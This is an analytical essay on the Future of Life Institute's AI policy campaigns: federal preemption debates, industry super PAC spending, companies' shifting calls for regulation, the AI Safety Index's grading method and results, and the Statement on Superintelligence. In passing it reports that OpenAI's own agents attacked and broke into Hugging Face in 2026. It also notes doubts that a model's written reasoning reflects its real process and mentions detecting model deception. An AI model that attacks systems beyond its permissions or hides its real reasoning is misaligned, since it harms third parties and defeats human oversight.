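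The industry's argument for a single national standard is stronger than FLI's rhetoric about Big Tech suggests. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports examples from Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can hire lawyers for every state, but a small one may have to withdraw its service from states where compliance is difficult. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman, made a geopolitical argument, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

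The argument against a patchwork of state laws is convincing for chatbots and children's apps, which many states regulate and many small firms make. It is less convincing for the frontier laws that FLI cares most about, which cover models that only a handful of very rich companies train. New York's governor had the state's RAISE Act rewritten to match California's similar law more closely. According to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, more than 130 civil society groups told Congress that the few state laws were "intentionally harmonized, not conflicting" and that the patchwork "has not materialized".

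The groups were objecting to a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published in June 2026. It was a more serious offer than the bans of 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, for three years states could regulate how AI is used but not how companies build it. The audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

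People who fear loss of control care most about how companies build AI. A three-year gap would also cover much of the period in which the companies expected AI to take over a good deal of AI research. "Three years is a lifetime in AI", said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, on the same panel as Schruers. But Fiefia thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. On that view, the dispute is more about whether states should give up their laws before Congress has proved it can replace them than about which government regulates frontier AI.

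### Money for candidates and money for adverts

In August 2025 supporters of the industry set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it began with $100 million to support candidates of both parties who were friendly to the industry and oppose those it thought were holding AI back.

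An offshoot, Build American AI, paid for policy adverts, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. In November it launched a $10 million campaign for a national policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025).

Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026 (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). It had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by June (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026) and held another $31.5 million at the end of that month (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). By mid-July, super PACs on both sides of the AI debate had spent $43.3 million on congressional races (WYSU, 2026).

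Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one that became law. Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to weaken the bill's reporting duties and penalties, after which Leading the Future supported the law but continued to oppose Bores, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished. The group accepted a binding state law once it was mild enough. Its campaign also showed other legislators that they might face heavy spending against them if they sponsored a stricter one, and this deterrent is more effective at keeping laws mild than arguing about their clauses.

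FLI answered in February 2026 with an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, said could cost up to $8 million. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars for each state. Hardin presented it as a reply to "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs". The $8 million maximum was about as much as Leading the Future had spent against Bores.

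The adverts were about work and family. One praised "hands that carve, shape, teach and care" and said that a machine can't take pride in a hard day's work. Aguirre said that Silicon Valley was making technology "designed not to help us, but to replace us". FLI told reporters that the campaign was pro-human and not anti-technology, according to The National (2026). A month later, it joined conservative and progressive groups in a declaration of "pro-human" principles. Jobs and children are probably better subjects than recursive self-improvement for a television audience in Iowa. The risk for FLI is that legislators will respond to such adverts with laws on companion chatbots, which several companies can accept and which would do nothing about the danger FLI was founded to prevent.

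Some of the AI industry's money supported regulation, although FLI's publicity suggested a fight between the industry and the public. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour regulation. That was two and a half times the most that FLI, which refuses donations from Anthropic, planned to spend on its adverts. Public First opposed the attempts to preempt state laws, although its co-founder Brad Carson said that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override them.

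### When the companies asked for rules

The attacks by OpenAI's own agents in the summer of 2026 made the company willing to ask for stricter regulation. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Forlini (2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*) saw a similar change in how OpenAI negotiated over a Californian chatbot law. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements. Three days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and regulation of every American frontier company.

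The companies' requests for rules baffled Trump, who asked on his social network when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that might "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported. Campaigners answer that companies ask for rules when they expect to write them. The requests still count against FLI's 2024 claim that the companies want to be accountable to no one. But they don't show that the claim was wrong about OpenAI when FLI made it, because OpenAI changed its mind only after its agents had broken into another company.

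On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it the first state framework for independent assessment of AI risks in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law sets out how outside organisations can check AI systems against state law, and a companion bill creates a public register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. At about the time Newsom's office announced the signing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company would support SB 813, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). OpenAI risked little by supporting the bill so late, and the two laws regulate auditors more than developers.

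FLI wanted audits to be compulsory for developers. On 16 September it joined consumer, civil rights and AI safety groups in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups wrote that audits "must be both mandatory and conducted independently" and that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding standards. They called the companies' voluntary commitments "a step forward" that reached only as far as the companies allowed. Aguirre had made a similar point in June, when he welcomed a White House order setting up an AI working group and added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026). In May, FLI had offered to work with "industry" as well as government on enforceable rules (Future of Life Institute, 2026), so it was still willing to cooperate with the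 companies where a law would hold them to the result.

Tegmark wants more than audits. He told Fox Business that America needed an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He had proposed this regulator, modelled on drug approval, in 2023. Under a law based on audits, a company may normally go ahead unless someone finds a reason to stop it. A company could sincerely support an audit law and still fight FLI over compulsory approval.

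The agreement the companies signed that month was far weaker than either. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put in place four layers of controls and audits. Their only firm promises are to meet regularly and work out standards, as Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* pointed out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus observed that it did not mention slowing down, which several of the company heads had endorsed two weeks earlier, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

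Zvi, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, was kinder, calling the accord "nonzero Actual Progress" rather than a step backwards. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. A company could therefore sign in good faith whether it wanted a law or hoped a voluntary accord would reduce the pressure on Congress to pass one, so a signature doesn't show which it wanted.

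FLI apparently published no statement on the accord. In mid-October, the newest items in its *Media room* were dated 24 and 28 September. In one, its policy director, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on the companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. The accord falls well short of the standard in the letter to the Senate.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, but would override state laws. The power to block a model is close to what FLI has wanted since 2023, and it might be worth giving up a few state transparency laws to get it. But two days later FLI signed the letter rejecting that trade and asking for a federal floor, a minimum that states could exceed. A floor is safer if Congress passes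 a weak law, but it does little for a company that complains about having to follow fifty sets of rules.

By then Obernolte and Trahan had turned their draft into the FRONTIER Act, under which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a revised version with a federal floor and a new category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. This version would give the companies the national rules they have asked for since 2024, but they would still have to follow stricter state rules. A company that objects only to the floor can offer to accept the audits in exchange for a single national standard. If it fights the audits too, FLI will have much better evidence for the charge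 that Aguirre made after the veto.

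## Grading the companies: the AI Safety Index

FLI could not make the companies accept independent audits, but in December 2024 it published its own assessment, the first AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies on safety. FLI had begun collecting the evidence in May, so the Index was not a reaction to Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which came ten weeks before the release. Three more editions followed, the latest in July 2026.

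The Index is also one of the few things that FLI and the companies still do together. DeepMind's founders helped FLI plan a conference in 2015, and in 2026 Google DeepMind filled in a questionnaire that FLI passed to the Index's graders.

### How a company gets its grade

FLI first chooses which companies to grade. For July 2026, it mainly wanted developers that had models near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard, and were still investing in new ones, according to its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is probably why it added Mistral. It kept DeepSeek, a Chinese company, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose.

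FLI then selects indicators, which are practices or results that it can compare across companies. It used 37 in July 2026, in six groups it calls domains. Its staff collect evidence on each indicator from company policies, research papers, safety tests, executives' testimony and news reports. They also send the companies a survey about matters that are often not public, such as what protection employees get if they report a danger. In 2026 FLI emailed the survey on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

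The evidence goes to a panel of outside experts, which had seven members in 2026. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in the domains they know well, and can add a short explanation. The experts decide how much each indicator counts. FLI asks them to grade the companies against a fixed standard, not against one another. In the first edition's scale for risk assessment, a C meant a serious effort "with notable limitations", and an F meant that the company had not seriously tried.

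FLI averages the experts' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It uses the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with values in between for pluses and minuses.

| Domain | Indicators | An example of what the experts look at | Anthropic's grade | Lowest score for that grade |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | 2.3 |
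| Current harms | 9 | Results on public safety tests | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AGI | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing how a model should behave | B+ | 3.3 |

The numbers in the last column average 2.55, lower than the 2.66 FLI gave Anthropic, because each letter covers a range of scores and the table shows the bottom of it. A C+ can be anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), confirms this because it printed the domain scores beside the letters, including a C+ for a score of 2.67. Anthropic's six domain scores that year averaged 2.13, the same as the overall score FLI published, while the minimum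 scores for its letters averaged 1.87.

Because FLI always rounds down, small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 in July 2026 was a C, 0.02 short of a C+, though FLI called it a C+ in one passage of the report. Even if all seven experts had graded every domain, a single expert raising OpenAI's grade by one letter in one domain would have added 0.024 to its score, about enough for a C+. The gap between OpenAI and Meta, at 1.32, is far too large for one expert to close. The Index is therefore better at sorting companies into broad groups than at showing which of two companies with similar scores is safer.

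Because the domains are weighted equally, a company with an F for existential safety and an A+ in every other domain would average 3.58, a B+. It could earn that grade with no plan for preventing loss of control, FLI's greatest fear.

### Four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Overall grades |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | Anthropic C (2.13), Google DeepMind D+ (1.55), OpenAI D+ (1.32), Zhipu AI D (1.11), xAI D- (0.75), Meta F (0.65) |
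| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | Anthropic C+ (2.64), OpenAI C (2.10), Google DeepMind C- (1.76), xAI D (1.23), Meta D (1.06), Zhipu AI F (0.62), DeepSeek F (0.37) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, xAI D, Z.ai D, Meta D, DeepSeek D, Alibaba Cloud D- |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | Anthropic C+ (2.66), OpenAI C (2.28), Google DeepMind C (2.01), Meta D+ (1.32), Z.ai D- (0.88), Alibaba Cloud D- (0.87), xAI F (0.65), DeepSeek F (0.47), Mistral F (0.33) |

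Anthropic has ranked first in every edition of the index, and no company has scored above a C+. Since 2024, the scores of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have improved, while those of xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) have fallen slightly.

Existential safety has been the weakest domain. In July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The Independent reported that seven months earlier no company had scored above a D, and that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI and Z.ai had failed. Anthropic had a D+ in the first edition, so it has made no visible progress in nineteen months.

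In 2026, the experts thought even the three highest-scoring companies had "no explicit safety strategy". These companies scored higher because they had published more research on controlling AI and helped outside researchers. Tegmark told Tech Brew (2025) that the reviewers found it "kind of jarring" for companies to pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it.

Some reviewers also doubted the companies' main research methods. One objected to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". That is true, but a company that detects deception during testing can still decide not to release the model. The objection is strongest when competition makes that decision unlikely. There were similar doubts about reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because that reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

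In 2026 the experts also thought Google's political behaviour did not match what Hassabis said in public about AI risk. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped their bans on military uses of their models. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model. Anthropic still had the highest grade for current harms, which shows how little a serious allegation can affect an average of nine indicators.

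### Weaker promises to pause

All six companies in the first edition had signed commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which included saying when they would pause development because they could not manage the risks. The panel's most noticed finding in July 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Anthropic would now only consider pausing, depending on its competitors. OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

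This is a serious charge, but the grades hardly reflect it. Between July 2025 and July 2026, all four companies rose in the safety frameworks domain:

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

The most likely reason is that the companies had published longer and more detailed frameworks, which the experts also credited. FLI had also changed how it prepared this domain. In 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI analysed the frameworks, while in 2026 FLI used SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence but left the scoring to the panel. Even so, a company can improve its grade by explaining its safeguards more fully while promising less.

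The panel wanted a pause to be a "genuine and unilateral red line", which goes further than the joint pause FLI asked for in 2023. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing with rivals, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. FLI replied that nobody had promised to go first and that the proposals lacked conditions for starting or ending a pause.

A company that fears a more reckless rival may be justified in refusing to stop all work alone. But that fear is a poor excuse for continuing after the company's own model crosses a danger threshold, because the model adds risk whatever the rival does. The old pledges were about such thresholds, and the companies made them knowing they had competitors. FLI was right to treat the change as a retreat, even though joint pauses are closer to what it originally asked for.

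Russell, who was on the panel, went further. The web page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The panel's findings don't quite support that, because a company that reserves the right to relax its rules if a rival does has not announced that it will release something it knows to be unsafe.

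### What the companies replied

For the first edition, xAI and Zhipu AI answered FLI's 85-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI decided not to support the project. If a company did not engage with the survey, FLI lowered its transparency grade by one step, a mild penalty of about 0.06 points in the overall score.

OpenAI changed its mind within seven months. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in July, praised the company for engaging "comprehensively" with the survey. xAI also answered again.

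In December 2025, five of the eight companies took part, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in FLI's press release. The companies' public comments on their grades had little substance. A Google DeepMind spokesperson promised to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company shared its safety frameworks and research to raise industry standards and tested its models "rigorously", according to The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025). The reply from xAI's press address was "Legacy media lies", apparently sent automatically.

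Anthropic, Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not immediately reply to requests for comment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) also listed OpenAI, whose statement may have come too late for some versions of the story. In their statements, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind disputed a particular grade or piece of evidence. They may have found little to correct, or preferred not to give the report more publicity.

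In July 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Musk's company, xAI, had answered every earlier survey and was the only original participant to stop cooperating with the Index. Musk had paid for FLI's first research grants.

Mistral, which came last, gave the most substantial reply. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the Index penalised companies that release open models, to which customers can add their own safety controls. It also said that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone was itself a risk, and that models outsiders can examine are a check on that power.

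Part of this complaint is fair. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from training away a model's safeguards, and a company that releases its models openly can hardly do this. In 2024, reviewers had criticised Meta's open releases for the same reason. But Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral also failed on safety frameworks and governance. It had published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblower policy, though it could publish both and keep its models open.

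### The panel and the questions

The companies said little about who was grading them, though a company that received an F would have some reason to question the choice of graders. Tegmark invited the first panel himself. FLI said it had chosen the members for their expertise and impartiality, and had preferred academics and nonprofit leaders to avoid conflicts of interest. FLI seems to count ties to the industry as a conflict of interest, but not past campaigning about the industry.

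Four people have graded every edition. One is Russell, who helped organise FLI's first conference and write its research priorities. Another is David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation, and Tegan Maharaj is a machine learning researcher at HEC Montréal. Axios noted that several of the reviewers shared FLI's worries about advanced AI.

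A panel like this probably lowers all the grades, especially for existential safety. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away would be unlikely to fail a company for having no plan to control it. There is less reason to think the panel favours one company over another, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed Krueger's statement, so they can't easily complain that the panel takes extinction seriously. Mistral's leaders, who have played down such risks, would have better grounds to complain.

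FLI does not publish each reviewer's grades, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed about a company or whether one harsh reviewer pulled its average down. Publishing the range of grades in each domain, without names, would solve this and still protect the reviewers' privacy. FLI does publish all the evidence it gave the panel, along with the companies' survey answers, so anyone who distrusts the reviewers can grade the companies themselves.

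FLI's influence over the questions is harder to defend, because it makes a company's safety grade depend partly on whether the company agrees with FLI. FLI chooses the indicators, and one of them is whether a company has endorsed the statement against superintelligence that FLI published in October 2025. Another is whether the company answered FLI's survey. A third covers the company's part in debates over AI laws, and in 2024 the reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against SB 1047, a bill FLI was backing.

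The three indicators have little effect on the overall scores. All of them belong to information sharing, a domain with ten indicators that counts for a sixth of the total. If a reviewer weighed the ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on all three would add about 0.2 to a company's overall score. Lobbying is also relevant evidence, since a company that resists every safety rule is probably less careful than it claims. But whether a company signed FLI's statement is very weak evidence of how safely it tests its models. Dropping that indicator would barely weaken the index and would remove an obvious target for critics.

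FLI's main response to the charge of bias is that independent experts do the grading. This only partly answers the charge, because FLI picks the experts, gathers their evidence and writes up the findings. However, FLI takes no money from the companies it grades. An auditor paid by a developer has a different, and arguably worse, conflict of interest.

### Disclosure and safety

FLI relies mostly on what the companies choose to disclose. It admits that it cannot verify their claims, and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor safety. It also cannot assess how well they protect their models from theft, because they rarely publish such details. A careful but secretive company could therefore score lower than a careless one that writes good reports.

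This happened, at least in part, in the first edition. xAI failed four of the six domains, including risk assessment, but scored highest of any company on transparency and communication. It had answered the survey and won praise for supporting SB 1047. Meta scored zero in that domain, partly because its leaders had repeatedly dismissed fears about extreme risks. Without that domain, Meta would have averaged 0.80, a D-, and xAI 0.45, an F, but including it reversed their places. The press coverage listed on the page for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) includes a Tom's Guide article with Meta's F in the headline.

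There is still a good argument for rewarding disclosure. The public has no reason to trust the result of a safety test that nobody outside the company can read, and secrecy lets a company quietly stop testing. But this argument supports grading disclosure separately, so that readers can see both how open and how careful each company is.

FLI does try to measure results in the domain for current harms, using public tests of how often a model helps with dangerous requests or gives untrue answers. It says these tests are only "a floor" and miss much of the real harm, such as chatbots allegedly encouraging suicide. In 2026 it added an indicator for serious incidents, and xAI failed the domain after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children.

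The fourth edition of FLI's Index gave OpenAI the highest score for risk assessment. The same month it was published, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had finished before the attack and could not have known about it, but their comments were fairly perceptive. They noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model had finished only after a period of wide use inside the company, and advised OpenAI to examine the risks of internal use beforehand. A reader who looked only at the grade would have thought OpenAI was the best in the industry at noticing such dangers.

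Disclosure is a different problem for Chinese companies, which may follow strict rules without publishing safety policies of their own. In July 2025 FLI acknowledged that it was grading them on voluntary self-governance, which is much less common in China, where the government already had binding rules on AI. FLI has since given the panel a summary of Chinese law for each domain. That helps, but as of July 2026 no binding national rule in China explicitly covered the extreme risks of the most advanced models, so a company that obeys the law still needs a plan for those risks. One reviewer described leaving the whole matter to the government as "complete passivity".

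### Comparing one edition with another

FLI's claim that the Index can track how companies change over time is doubtful for the first two editions. Between December 2024 and July 2025, FLI cut the indicators from 42 to 33, dropping subjects such as carbon offsets, boards of directors and mission statements. Two of the seven reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, left the panel, and one joined. Over the same period, OpenAI's score rose by 0.78, Anthropic's by 0.51, xAI's by 0.48 and Meta's by 0.41.

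Some of the rise in scores reflected real changes, such as OpenAI answering the survey and publishing its whistleblower policy. But the new indicators probably account for part of it, since four companies are unlikely to have become so much safer in seven months. Zhipu AI's score fell by 0.49, although there is little sign that it had become more careless.

Later comparisons are safer because FLI carried over 35 indicators from December 2025 to July 2026 and added only two, on serious incidents and military use. The first edition had also covered military work, but FLI then dropped the subject. Both additions are more likely to lower a grade than to raise it, so they may have contributed to the declines at OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek. xAI's fall from a D to an F looks too steep for two indicators to explain.

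### "Not to shame anybody"

When the first edition came out, Tegmark told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody". The remark also appears in a post on an AI education forum, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

The reports offer some support for this. Since July 2025 FLI has given each company a list of improvements, which it said would take "relatively modest effort", and in 2026 it also listed what six of the nine companies had done well. Before the first edition it considered a small bonus for smaller companies and those with weaker models, but dropped the idea to keep the method simple after finding that the bonus would not have changed the companies' ranking.

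FLI's publicity has a different tone. Hardin (2024), in *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures*, led with the companies' failings in the first edition. In the title of its July 2025 press release, FLI announced that Google DeepMind had fallen behind OpenAI, and in the text it quoted Russell's verdict that some companies were "making token efforts, but none are doing enough". With the fourth edition, Tegmark said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

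By then FLI was also more open about how the Index was supposed to work. A two-page summary of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Such pressure works because companies dislike looking worse than their rivals. Tegmark may sincerely have wanted companies to improve more than he wanted to embarrass them, but FLI can't fine anyone or stop a release, so embarrassment is its only way to make a grade matter.

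Using shame in this way is legitimate, and it suits companies caught in a race because a public ranking gives them something to compete over besides speed. The risk is that a company with a very low grade gives up on the ranking, as xAI may have done.

### Whether the grades changed anything

Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He said there had been little interest at first, but more than half the companies now answered it, which "shows that they care".

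Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all answered the questionnaire in 2026, and none of them had done so properly in 2024. FLI prints the answers in full, which has made new information public. But participation itself improves a company's grade, and filling in a questionnaire takes a large company almost no effort. Participation shows that the companies care about how they look in the Index, but it doesn't show that they have become safer.

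A better test is to take the advice that FLI gave in July 2025 and see what the companies had done a year later.

| Company | What FLI recommended in July 2025 | What FLI reported in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish its full whistleblower policy | Done |
| Google DeepMind and Meta | Publish their full whistleblower policies | Not done, though they had disclosed some details or related policies |
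| xAI | Publish its whistleblower policy and strengthen its draft safety framework | No policy; a published framework with thresholds that reviewers thought did not bind it |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul | Not done |
| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework | Not done |
| All companies | Publish a first plan for controlling AGI, "however imperfect" | Reviewers found no credible plan |

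Anthropic's whistleblower policy is the change that the Index is most likely to have caused. FLI asked for something specific and easy to do, named a rival that had already done it, and got what it asked for within a year. The timing fits, but Anthropic does not seem to have said that the Index was the reason. OpenAI had published its own policy earlier, after journalists revealed that it had tried to stop former employees from criticising the company. Embarrassment can clearly change a policy of this kind, though OpenAI's came from the press rather than the Index.

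The new safety frameworks are weaker evidence of the Index's influence. In December 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one, and by July 2026 Meta and xAI had too. But Meta and xAI had both promised in Seoul to publish frameworks before the Index existed, and FLI itself linked the latest round of frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States.

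In at least one case the companies did less of something FLI had rewarded. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic as the only company to have run trials with human volunteers to test whether its AI could help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, the reviewers found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models in the Index. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment was a C+ both times, so a company could apparently skip these slow, expensive trials without lowering its grade.

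## Campaigning without the companies, and OpenAI's subpoenas

The companies filled in FLI's questionnaires for the Index, but they had no part in the campaigns FLI began in October 2025. FLI hoped these campaigns would turn voters, churches and unions against the race to superintelligence. By then OpenAI was demanding documents from FLI and other nonprofits because it suspected that Musk was behind its critics.

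### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI launched the statement on 22 October 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

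Scientists judge whether the first condition is met and the public judges the second, so the companies have no say in either. A laboratory might meet the first through years of good research, but it can't engineer public consent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* says in its preamble that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within a decade. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform everyone on "essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI's press release, which its website now dates to March 2026, says "most cognitive tasks" instead (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A ban using the second definition would apply much earlier, because a system could beat everyone at most tasks and still be poor at some.

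The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but most of the well-known names came from outside AI. The right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pope's adviser on AI, two evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Meghan, and the musician will.i.am. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. By July 2026 FLI's website counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

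Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll of Americans. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark inferred from the last figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the other 95% presumably included people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under some rules. A smaller but still large majority, the 64%, held a view closer to what FLI was asking for.

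Aguirre cited the poll to criticise the companies. "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK", he said. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." He also said the companies were racing towards AI "designed to replace people", and he used a similar phrase in FLI's adverts four months later.

### The executives who did not sign

Futurism noted that Altman, Amodei, Musk, Suleyman and David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, were missing. Suleyman had signed FLI's 2015 letter as a founder of DeepMind and now ran Microsoft's AI division. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Futurism called Altman's silence "striking" because he had signed earlier warnings about AI.

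Neither Futurism nor FLI's release mentions whether FLI had invited any of them. FLI has since made endorsement of the statement an indicator in its Index, so the companies must know that it wants their support. At least one employee of a leading laboratory, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, signed the statement, but he had no power to commit the company.

An executive who felt trapped by competition had some reason to sign, because the ban would also bind his rivals. But he would have been asking governments to forbid what his company had told its investors and staff it was trying to build. Most of the same people had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, which did not call for a ban.

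In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi placed FLI's text between the two documents of 2023. He signed it, although he had refused to sign the pause letter, which asked for an immediate pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement would let companies keep building ordinary AI and forbid only projects that might plausibly produce a superintelligence. Zvi pointed out that its loudest critics tended to think superintelligence was many years away, in which case a sensible ban would hardly affect them for years.

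Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark later that year, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any detailed version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign". He thought that stopping every developer in every country would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

Ball had a more specific objection to the first condition. Without research, nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, and he did not see how much of the existing research could continue under the ban. He said he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed FLI added the condition to win over people like Ball.

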